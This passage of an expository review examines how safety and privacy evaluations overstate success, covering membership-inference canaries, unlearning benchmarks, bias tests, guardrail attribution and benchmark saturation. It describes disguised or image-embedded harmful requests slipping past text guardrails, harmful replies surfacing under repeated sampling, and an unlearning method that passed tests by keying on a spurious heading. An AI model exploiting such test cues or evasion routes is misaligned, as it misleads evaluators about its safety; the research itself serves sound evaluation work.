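where TPR and FPR are the pooled rates and |*D*| is the number of records in the test, members and non-members together. Guessing at random makes the rates equal, and the one exposed person adds at most 1/|*D*| on average over random choices of training data. With 50,000 records this is 0.002 percentage points, which no tester would notice. If the tester measures the victim alone, the true-positive rate is 100% with no false positives.

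### Five defences under the stricter count

Aerni and colleagues applied the per-record idea to five methods. HAMP discourages the model from being too confident, then replaces its confidence scores with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. RelaxLoss keeps the training loss from falling too low. SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate, for each record, only the models that weren't trained on that record. Data-free distillation trains the final model entirely on synthetic images. The fifth method, self-supervised learning, trains the model mostly on images without their labels. Aerni and colleagues included it to show how a standard attack can miss leaks in an unusual design, although it isn't meant as a privacy defence.

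Training 20,000 models for every defence would have taken too much computation. The researchers instead planted 500 "canaries", records chosen to be about as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones, and trained 64 models per defence, each with a random half of the canaries. For ordinary models they used mislabelled images as canaries, and the attack did about as well on these as on the most vulnerable real image. Self-supervised learning doesn't use labels during most of its training, so for those models they used ImageNet pictures that did not belong in the dataset.

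They also adapted the attack to the defence where necessary. Against HAMP, for instance, they ignored the scrambled scores and checked only whether the model correctly labelled 18 shifted and flipped versions of each image. The table gives the true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. DP-SGD, a training method with a mathematical privacy guarantee, appears at three noise levels.

| Method | Classifier's accuracy | Pooled, standard attack | Canaries, adapted attack |
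|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, most noise | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
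| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

Data-free distillation appeared to be the most private of the five methods on the pooled measure but ranked second to last on the canaries. The pooled measure overstated the privacy of all five methods and was also misleading for choosing between them.

However, the last two columns differ in more than the counting method. Some of the increase for HAMP and self-supervised learning comes from a better attack, and the attack on self-supervised learning had access to the model's internals. SELENA's 52.7% depends on canaries with a duplicate in the data. Its developers had proved that its first stage leaks nothing about a record when queried only on that record, and they thought mislabelled near-duplicates were unlikely in practice. Aerni and colleagues found a few in CIFAR-10, including a bird labelled "airplane" that closely resembles another bird. With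 mislabelled canaries but no planted duplicates, the attack still found 13.8%, about twice the pooled figure.

Whether these results make the defences false successes depends on what their developers promised. If they promised to protect each person in the data, the defences failed a test of that promise. If they promised only to keep the share of exposed people small, the pooled figures still support the claim, at least against the standard attack. Aerni and colleagues complain that papers in this field rarely say which they mean.

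### A proven limit and a measured one

Differential privacy is a strict criterion, because it limits what an attacker can learn about any record in any dataset. DP-SGD, the usual way to achieve it, caps the influence of each record at every training step and adds random noise. Two numbers, *ε* and *δ*, describe the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller *ε* means more privacy. For any attack on any one record,

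$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\epsilon}\cdot \mathrm{FPR}+\delta$$

Here the two rates describe repeated training runs with and without that record, so adding other people cannot dilute them. With *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0.00001, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can have a true-positive rate of at most 0.27%. With *ε* = 8, the bound at that false-positive rate is above 1, so it no longer limits the attacker.

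The versions of DP-SGD in the table have no useful guarantee. Their *ε* is about 3,600 for the one with the most noise and more than a hundred million for the other two. Aerni and colleagues chose these settings deliberately, because strong guarantees need so much noise that the classifier becomes much less accurate. None of the evaluations of the five methods had included a version of DP-SGD above 80% accuracy, and such a weak baseline makes a new defence look good. With less noise and modern training techniques, DP-SGD matched HAMP's accuracy and leaked about a tenth as much.

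The 2.7% for the noisiest DP-SGD was measured using LiRA with the worst of three kinds of canary. As with the image defences, an attack can only show that a method leaks at least a certain amount, and only a proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. A stronger attack might find more leakage, though Aerni and colleagues knew of none for an attacker who sees only the finished model.

However, a proof can greatly overstate the risk for ordinary data, because it must hold even for the strangest possible dataset. Requiring a small *ε* therefore rules out some models that leak very little in practice. Anyone who relies on measurements instead will accept some models that a later attack breaks. No method in the study combined very high accuracy with good protection for the most vulnerable records. When Aerni and colleagues raised DP-SGD's accuracy to 91.8%, the attack found 63.2% of the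 canaries. This trade-off may be unavoidable, since theoretical work suggests that a classifier must memorise some rare examples to reach the highest accuracy.

### The worst group

Averages also hide failures in ordinary classification, where there is no attacker. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appeared on water, so a model could score well by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. A standard model classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average but only 60.0% in its worst group.

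If a group makes up 1.2% of the images, a model can misclassify 40% of that group and lose only about half a percentage point of average accuracy. On a task of telling blond hair from dark in images of celebrity faces, average accuracy was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

Sagawa and colleagues trained the model to minimise its loss on whichever group was doing worst, a method called group DRO. At first this hardly helped on the faces, because the model had memorised the training data and so had almost no loss on any group. When they also stopped training early, worst-group accuracy on the faces rose to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell to 91.8%. People who measure worst-group accuracy can therefore often improve it. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), an experiment with groups defined by race and income found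 that group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 8% to 56% and also raised average accuracy, from 55% to 70%.

Worst-group accuracy has become the usual measure for this problem, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still uses it as the main one, with groups defined in advance. It is stricter than an overall average, but it is still an average within each group and depends on who chose the groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species appeared in the smallest Waterbirds group. One method had very good worst-group accuracy on the original data, but its accuracy fell by about 34.7% after the change.

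Small groups are also hard to measure. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that several corrections gave erratic results, probably because the data used to choose between models contained only two examples of each minority group. Accuracy on each of these groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Improving one worst-case score can make another worse. *Change is Hard* (2023) found that worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision moved in opposite directions. Worst-case precision is how often the model is right when it predicts a class, measured for the class where that rate is lowest. A model can find more members of a rare class by predicting that class more often, but it then makes more false predictions of it.

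### No failures in a thousand trials

A test set may contain no example at all of the failure that matters, and then even a worst-case score over the test set will be perfect. Basic probability gives a limit on how reassuring this is. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

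$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 such trials, the limit is about 0.3%, or up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

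The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of the same ten prompts provide much less information than a thousand separate prompts.

Language models complicate this because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely reply, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

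An automatic judge decided which replies were harmful, so these figures are sensitive to its mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to about 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. The direction of the result is credible, but the exact percentages are reliable only if the judge is very accurate.

### Forecasting what a small test misses

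Nobody can run millions of trials for every behaviour, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from fewer. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model, sample from it, and correct for the difference between the two. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the real model to give a particular harmful reply, each such reply counts as a hundredth of one. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording can be far off for another.

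Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the variation between requests by measuring the probability that each request in a small test produces the bad behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. After a logarithmic transformation, the highest of these probabilities rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit the line to the ten highest values and extend it to larger numbers of requests. In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

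A forecast that can be off by a factor of ten either way is useful for deciding whether to worry, but rather loose for setting a pass mark. Across all the settings Jones and colleagues tested, the forecasts of the worst request were too low 34% of the time. Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword as a stand-in for harm in general. Jones and colleagues also assumed that real requests would come from the same source as the test requests, but attackers adapt. They checked the method only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, and a model with billions of requests a day is well beyond that.

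In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. They find prompts that produce somewhat bad responses, search near those prompts for ones that produce worse responses, and multiply the probabilities of passing each stage. If one in ten prompts passes at each of four stages, the final behaviour has a probability of one in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long outputs. But they drew their prompts from an artificial distribution and warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

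These methods are still immature. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of generating realistic examples of rare behaviours and reports that no earlier training method beats the simple baseline of collecting true examples by repeated sampling and training the model on them. The rarer the behaviour, the more sampling this baseline needs to collect those examples.

### When an average is the right measure

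Averages are still the right measure for many harms, because those harms add up. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours in 1% of a million conversations, it annoys 10,000 people, and halving the rate halves the annoyance. The total harm is the number of uses multiplied by the average harm per use, so the developer needs the average. The worst case would be useless here, because some question will always get a wrong answer.

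Worst-case measures can also mislead. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a model trained against too broad a set of possibilities is optimised for implausible ones. Jones and colleagues similarly warn that searching directly for bad behaviour can turn up examples too rare to occur in practice.

The single worst event matters more when one occurrence does damage that nobody can undo, such as handing a capable group working instructions for a chemical weapon. The relevant quantity is then the chance of at least one failure over the whole period of use. Jones and colleagues call this aggregate risk, and for *n* requests with failure probabilities $p_1,\ldots,p_n$ it is

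$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If a system handles a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure that day is about 63%. No individual request looks dangerous, so a tester who checked only the worst request would miss the problem. The worst case also matters when an attacker can pick the weakest point, or when the same person is harmed every time, such as the customer whose record is easy to identify.

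Even a developer who cares only about total harm can be misled by the average harm measured in a test. Suppose a common failure happens once in 100 uses and causes one unit of harm, while a rare one happens once in 10,000 uses and causes a million units. The common failure contributes an average of 0.01 units per use, and the rare one contributes 100. But a test of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of containing no rare failures, in which case its average would be too low by a factor of about 10,000.

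## The same claims tested with different questions

A test can miss rare failures because it is too small, and it can miss common ones if none of its questions would reveal them. Several research teams have therefore retested methods that had passed their original tests, keeping each method's stated aim but changing the questions.

These experiments need a comparison, because the new questions may be harder. The best experiments also ask the same questions of an untreated model, or of one that behaves as the treated model should. A bad result shows that the earlier success was false only if the new questions still measure the developers' original aim.

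### Forget questions and retain questions

Machine unlearning, in its original narrow form, aims for a model that nobody can distinguish from one that never saw certain training data, such as the records of someone who has asked for their deletion. Researchers call those data the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, write the usual approximate version of this aim as

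$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau$$

*Θ′* is the unlearned model and *Θ_R* is a model retrained on the retain set. Training involves chance, so $\mathcal{L}$ denotes the probability distribution over the models it could produce. *Dist* measures the difference between the two distributions, and *τ* is the largest difference the developer accepts.

Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, so benchmarks test unlearning with questions instead. Forget questions cover the material to be removed, and retain questions cover what the model should still know. In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked at 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82% evaluated unlearning this way. Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, accounted for 31% of the papers. TOFU contains 4,000 questions and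 answers about 200 invented authors. A developer trains a model on all of them, then tries to remove 1%, 5% or 10%. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security as a proxy for dangerous expertise. Its retain questions come from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

Both benchmarks ask questions about what the model should forget separately from questions about what it should remember. Thaker and colleagues joined a TOFU question about an author the model should have forgotten to one about an author it should remember, and changed nothing else. A model retrained without the forget data made up an answer to the first and got the second right, which is what successful unlearning should look like. The unlearned models tended to handle both questions the same way. In one example, a model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either question. Another used ECO,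 a method that sorts questions into the two kinds and garbles the forget questions before the model processes them. It still answered both correctly.

Both methods had scored well on retain questions asked alone but lost much of that score on the paired questions, mostly because the models trained with them produced refusals instead of answers. Gradient ascent, an older and cruder method that trains the model to do worse on the forget data, scored lower on the questions asked alone, but its score hardly changed on the paired ones.

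The change to WMDP was smaller. In each retain question, Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong answer with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, which appears often in the forget data. The correct answer stayed the same, and they removed questions where the new option might have been right. The original model generally scored slightly higher than before, presumably because the odd option was easy to rule out. A model treated with RMU, the method WMDP's developers had proposed, lost about 28 percentage points across all subjects and nearly 30 in college biology, which left it close to guessing. A version trained further to make the unlearning more robust did worse than guessing in every category.

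This result shows that RMU damaged harmless knowledge that the benchmark had recorded as intact, not that it left dangerous knowledge in the model. The original model handled the new option, so the unlearning must have caused the damage. RMU's developers wanted to remove one kind of knowledge and keep the rest. The altered questions test whether the rest was kept, and they show that the earlier verdict on this was a false success. Few users will see a virus listed as an answer to an algebra problem, but the same failure could affect ordinary use because many harmless questions mention viruses.

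A method can also get a good forget score without making the model forget anything. Thaker and colleagues left the model unchanged and added a filter that searches each TOFU question and answer for the full names of the forgotten authors and returns a refusal if it finds one. The filter caught every question in the two smaller forget sets and 99.7% of those in the largest, and it left all the retain answers correct. On WMDP, they found that an early version of ECO had learned to recognise retain questions by the word "college" in a heading that the testing software added. Without the heading, its sorting accuracy was 37%, which is worse than chance.

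The benchmarks' developers had warned about this. The WMDP paper says that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning", and the TOFU paper notes that TOFU does not cover every scenario. TOFU's official criterion, which compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, would also reject the name filter, because a retrained model makes up answers about the missing authors instead of refusing. The lenient criterion came largely from later papers that dropped this comparison and counted only wrong or missing answers. According to Thaker and colleagues, most papers that use these benchmarks cite them uncritically as measures of success.

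### Unlearning tests since 2024

Many of the same researchers then turned the paired questions into a larger benchmark, *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), which combines forget and retain questions for four existing datasets. Unlearning methods did much worse on it than on the original tests, and simple methods such as gradient ascent often matched or beat newer ones. Some of the apparent progress since gradient ascent may therefore have been limited to forget and retain questions asked separately.

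Hu and colleagues also give an example that fits neither category. Someone asks a model that has unlearned information about biological weapons whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine made from a toxin that could also serve as a weapon. Until somebody decides what the model should know about it, neither an answer nor a refusal counts as a mistake.

By 2026 most evaluations still counted a model as having forgotten something if it failed to give the original answer. Yoon, Jun and No compared four leading benchmarks with the formal aim of unlearning. TOFU includes a retrained model for comparison. MUSE uses one to check for privacy leaks, but it measures memorisation by how much the model's answers overlap with the original text. RWKU, which covers facts about famous people, has no retrained model, and neither does WMDP. Yoon, Jun and No regard these two as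 tests of whether a model suppresses knowledge, which is useful to measure but differs from the formal aim.

They illustrate the difference with a developer who trained a model on worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission and then has to remove the solutions' influence. If the model refuses to answer those particular problems, it passes a test that checks only whether the answers are missing. But the solutions may still make it better at mathematics than a model retrained without them.

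Yoon, Jun and No also answer several objections. One is that many companies only need a model not to reveal certain information, so a model that reliably withholds it is enough. They agree, but would not call this unlearning. Another is that nobody can afford to retrain the largest models for comparison. They accept a substitute, such as a smaller retraining experiment, if the developers say what it is replacing.

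Changing the language of the questions can also change the verdict. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) asked about TOFU's invented authors in five languages. They used TOFU's official criterion, which compares how strongly the unlearned and retrained models favour correct answers over wrong ones. A method passes if a statistical test gives a p-value above 0.1, meaning the test found no clear difference between the models. Of seven methods tried on Llama 3 in English, only one passed, with a p-value of 0.257.

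After that method removed the facts in English, the model also passed in Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi in its own script. Bilingual reviewers had approved 96.5% of a sample of the Hindi translations, so translation errors are unlikely to explain the failure.

Lizzo and Heck describe their aim as stronger than the benchmark's. They want to know whether someone could still get the information by another route, and they accept that a fixed set of questions can support a narrower claim. The English verdict is therefore correct for English questions, but it becomes a false success if a developer uses it to tell people that their information is gone. The evidence is limited because the language comparison covers one unlearning method and invented facts that the models learned late in training.

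The pass mark is also fairly lenient, because a high p-value can mean either that the two models behave alike or that the test had too few questions to detect a difference. Researchers have started to check the metrics using models whose training history they know. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) uses 30 models trained on the forget data and 30 trained without it, and measures how well each of 20 metrics separates the two groups. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar check on 13 metrics for models that process both images and text. The metrics differed in how well they separated the groups and in how stable their results were after a harmless compression of the model. If a developer reports only one metric, the result may therefore depend partly on which one they chose.

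### Word vectors that pass the bias measure

Work on social bias had run into a similar problem before large language models existed. Many programs then represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from text, so that words with similar uses had similar vectors. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that these vectors also picked up stereotypes. One set completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector points along the difference between "he" and "she":

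$$\text{bias}(w)=\vec{w}\cdot(\vec{he}-\vec{she})$$

To remove the bias, they computed a single gender direction from ten pairs of words and subtracted each neutral word's component along it. If *g* is that direction, scaled to length one, the corrected vector is

$$\vec{w}'=\vec{w}-(\vec{w}\cdot\vec{g})\,\vec{g}$$

The corrected vector has no component along *g*, so the method gets a perfect score on a measure based on *g*. But the subtraction barely affects how similar two neutral words are to each other. For any two words *w* and *v*,

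$$\vec{w}\cdot\vec{v}=\vec{w}'\cdot\vec{v}'+(\vec{w}\cdot\vec{g})(\vec{v}\cdot\vec{g})$$

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a component of 0.2 along the gender direction. Removing these components lowers the similarity between the two words by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and other jobs that people associate with women.

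*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) measured how much of this grouping remained. The researchers tested Bolukbasi and colleagues' corrected vectors and a second set, GN-GloVe, whose developers had built the correction into the training. They excluded words that refer to one gender by definition, such as "mother". In one test, they took the 1,000 most biased of the remaining words, half male and half female by the original measure, and used a program to sort their vectors into two groups without gender labels. In another, they trained a program on 1,000 labelled words and used it to predict the gender association of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right about half the time in both tests.

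| Test | Vectors | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting into two groups | Corrected afterwards | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Sorting into two groups | GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% |
| Predicting gender association | Corrected afterwards | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Predicting gender association | GN-GloVe | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The original developers could reply that they defined a measure and reduced the bias on that measure, as they said they would. Gonen and Goldberg themselves call the first method a perfect solution for removing the gender direction. A longer version of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper mentions the remaining grouping, which it calls "indirect bias", but Gonen and Goldberg point out that the paper doesn't measure this bias before and after the correction.

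The sorting test may also exaggerate the remaining stereotypes. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and vectors that stopped grouping them together would have lost part of the words' meaning. A separate test on professions is less open to this objection. Gonen and Goldberg counted the male-associated words near each profession and correlated the count with the profession's original bias. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.61 for the vectors corrected after training, and from 0.82 to 0.79 for GN-GloVe.

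These results therefore contradict the claim that the vectors are gender-neutral, but not the claim that neutral words are now equally far from "he" and "she". Gonen and Goldberg care about gender neutrality because a program that screens job applications could learn to favour men from the words that remain grouped. They did not build such a program, so their results show that the information is available but don't measure how much harm it would do.

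### Language models that pass tests for explicit bias

Developers train chatbots to avoid openly prejudiced statements, and by 2024 the standard tests found few. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first ran GPT-4 on three of these tests. One, BBQ, includes questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as which of two unemployed people did not work hard enough to keep their job. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. The other two tests also found little or no bias.

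They then adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so they gave it two names or group labels and a list of words, and asked it to write one of the two next to each word. For names *a* and *b*, and word lists *A* and *B* that match the stereotypes of each, the score is

$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(a,A)}{N(a,A)+N(a,B)}+\frac{N(b,B)}{N(b,A)+N(b,B)}-1$$

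where *N(a,A)* is the number of words from list *A* that the model pairs with name *a*. Suppose the list has seven words about weddings and seven about offices. If the model gives Julia five wedding words and two office words, and Ben the rest, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. A perfectly stereotyped answer scores 1, and random pairing averages about 0. In one example with the labels "black" and "white", GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

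Bai and colleagues ran this word test and a decision test on eight models, using 33,600 different prompts that covered 21 stereotypes. In a typical decision prompt, the model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the white candidate for the executive post. Across all the models, decisions showed a statistically significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, although the bias on sexual orientation favoured gay candidates. The models refused only about 20% of the decision prompts.

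GPT-4 showed less bias when Bai and colleagues described one person and asked for a yes or no than when they asked it to compare people. For example, when asked about one person, it agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science. Comparison is the more realistic test for hiring, because an employer with one post and several applicants must compare them.

BBQ measures whether a model jumps to a stereotyped conclusion without evidence, and GPT-4 rarely did. That result holds, but calling GPT-4 unbiased because of it would be a broader claim, and the hiring decisions are direct evidence against that claim.

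The word test is weaker evidence because it makes the model divide words between two groups, and associating "wedding" with Julia harms nobody by itself. Bai and colleagues do not necessarily want a model without any such associations, because it might be unable to recognise a stereotype. However, they found that the odds of a biased decision by GPT-4 were 2.68 times as high for each one-point increase in its word score. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word list may have influenced its decision.

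Dialect can be used to test for racial bias without mentioning race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave tweets in African American English or Standardized American English to 12 versions of five language models and measured which adjectives the models linked to the writer. In one setup, they used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into Standardized American English, so the meaning stayed the same.

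When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions, such as "brilliant". When given only text in African American English, their strongest associations were all negative, such as "lazy". Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without human feedback (people's ratings of a model's answers). They scored each model's top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average for direct questions rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. The average for dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

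The models' decisions about people also differed by dialect. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in the standard dialect. They sentenced defendants described as guilty of murder to death in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. Experiments with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with deliberately garbled text suggested that the models were not simply reacting to non-standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the figures are evidence of a bias but do not estimate its effect in practice.

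Hofmann and colleagues call this covert racism "a different problem" that current training methods do not address. By that description, developers succeeded in reducing open racism, and the dialect test measures something new. The developers could add that the usual examples for human feedback training do not teach a model to treat the two dialects alike, so nobody should have expected it to. But Hofmann and colleagues also warn that people may conclude from the fall in open racism that racism in language models is solved. Declaring that broader problem solved would be a false success, because it includes how a model treats people as well as what it says about them.

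*Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites separate evidence that explicit and implicit bias often diverge, and that removing explicit bias may leave implicit bias in place. However, the newest models in these two experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gap is in current models.

### How much of the refusing a guardrail does

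Companies often put a guardrail, a separate program that screens requests, in front of a chatbot. The chatbot can also refuse by itself because of its own training. Papers on guardrails usually report the result for the two together and credit it to the guardrail. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated them. A guardrail that blocks a request returns a fixed message and the chatbot never answers, so no refusal can belong to both. If *G* is the number of requests the guardrail blocks and *M* is the number the chatbot refuses by itself, the guardrail's share is

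$$\frac{G}{G+M}$$

The experiment used one text guardrail in front of two chatbots, with the same 100 harmful requests in every setting. The settings differed only in what the guardrail read.

| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the chatbot | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, because the request was in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
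| The original request, before the attacker disguised it | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last setting cannot occur in a deployed system, because an attacker who disguises a request does not also send the original. Yet evaluations have given defences the original text, which can greatly change their scores. With the original text, attacks succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 25% to 48% when the guardrail read what the attacker had sent. For another defence, ECSO, the largest measured benefit was a 63-point fall in the attack success rate. When ECSO read only what the attacker had sent, the fall was three points, which could have been chance.

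ECSO's published code stores the prompt in a single field, so it cannot distinguish the attacker's text from the original request. Zhang, Guan and colleagues found the same gap in the benchmark and in four other published testing programs. People who copied the code faithfully would have repeated the mistake without knowing it, so carelessness is not the main explanation.

The defence was meant to stop disguised requests, and giving it only the attacker's text tests whether it does. A large benefit that disappears under this test was a false success. The 0% result is different because a text guardrail receives no images, and its developers can fairly say they never claimed it would block requests hidden in them. The people at fault are those who put the guardrail in front of a chatbot that accepts images and then credit it with the chatbot's refusals.

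Zhang, Guan and colleagues stress that the share shows which part of the system refused, not how safe the system is. It also doesn't show how much safety the guardrail adds, since the chatbot might have refused many of the blocked requests anyway. Measuring that requires running the chatbot without the guardrail. In one test with 100 requests in images, a system with a guardrail that reads images refused all 100, and the guardrail had blocked 99 of them. A system with a text guardrail refused 91, though the guardrail had blocked none. With a different chatbot that often answered such requests, attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a guardrail, 2% with the one that reads images, and about 60% with either of two text guardrails.

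## What surveys of safety benchmarks found

Retesting a few methods at a time can expose weak tests but can't show how common they are. To find that out, researchers have surveyed dozens or hundreds of benchmarks and recorded features such as how close the top scores are and whether anyone graded the severity of failures.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks for language models. They began with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports from major developers, including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They kept the text benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and a reasonably current public leaderboard. They then added some from highly cited papers and others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps.

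The survey fairly represents what developers report, but most of its benchmarks measure capabilities such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The few safety benchmarks include AIR-Bench, which covers requests that break regulations or company policies, and TruthfulQA, which consists of questions about common misconceptions. The survey is therefore evidence of how benchmarks in general become saturated, but it doesn't give a saturation rate for safety benchmarks.

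Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but not close to the benchmark's ceiling. Stagnation may mean that current models have all reached the same limit, or that the test is faulty. OpenAI reported that in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions.

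To measure saturation, they compare the best score on a leaderboard, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$. They divide the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce:

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of questions. The index *S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when *S* is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

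The usual formula for a standard error has *α* = 1, so every question counts. Akhtar and colleagues set *α* to 0.5, which makes a test of 10,000 questions count as one of 100. They did this because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the usual formula the largest ones would rarely appear saturated.

This choice can decide the verdict. Suppose the best model gets 95% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth best gets 93%:

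| *α* | Questions counted | *R* | *S* | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.96 | about 0 | Very low |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.70 | High |
| 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.996 | Very high |

The better model answered 200 more questions correctly, a difference that an ordinary statistical test would easily detect. Yet with *α* = 0.5, the benchmark still counts as highly saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their own results depended on such choices. When they changed *α* from 0.5 to 1, only 18.3% of the benchmarks (11 of 60) stayed in the same category, out of five. When they changed it to 0 instead, 23.3% did. Comparing the best model with the third best instead of the fifth kept 48.3% in the same category. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92, and most benchmarks that changed category moved only to a neighbouring one.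 The index is therefore reasonable for judging whether one benchmark is more saturated than another. A count of saturated benchmarks is less reliable, because it depends on *α* and on the cut-off of 0.7, and researchers could defend other values for both.

The cut-off also conflicts with another rule in the same paper, under which the top scores are statistically indistinguishable when *R* is 1.96 or less, equivalent to an *S* of about 0.02 or more. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, has an *R* of 1.23 and an *S* of 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues put it in the low category and say it still separates models well, but its top five models are statistically indistinguishable by the 1.96 rule.

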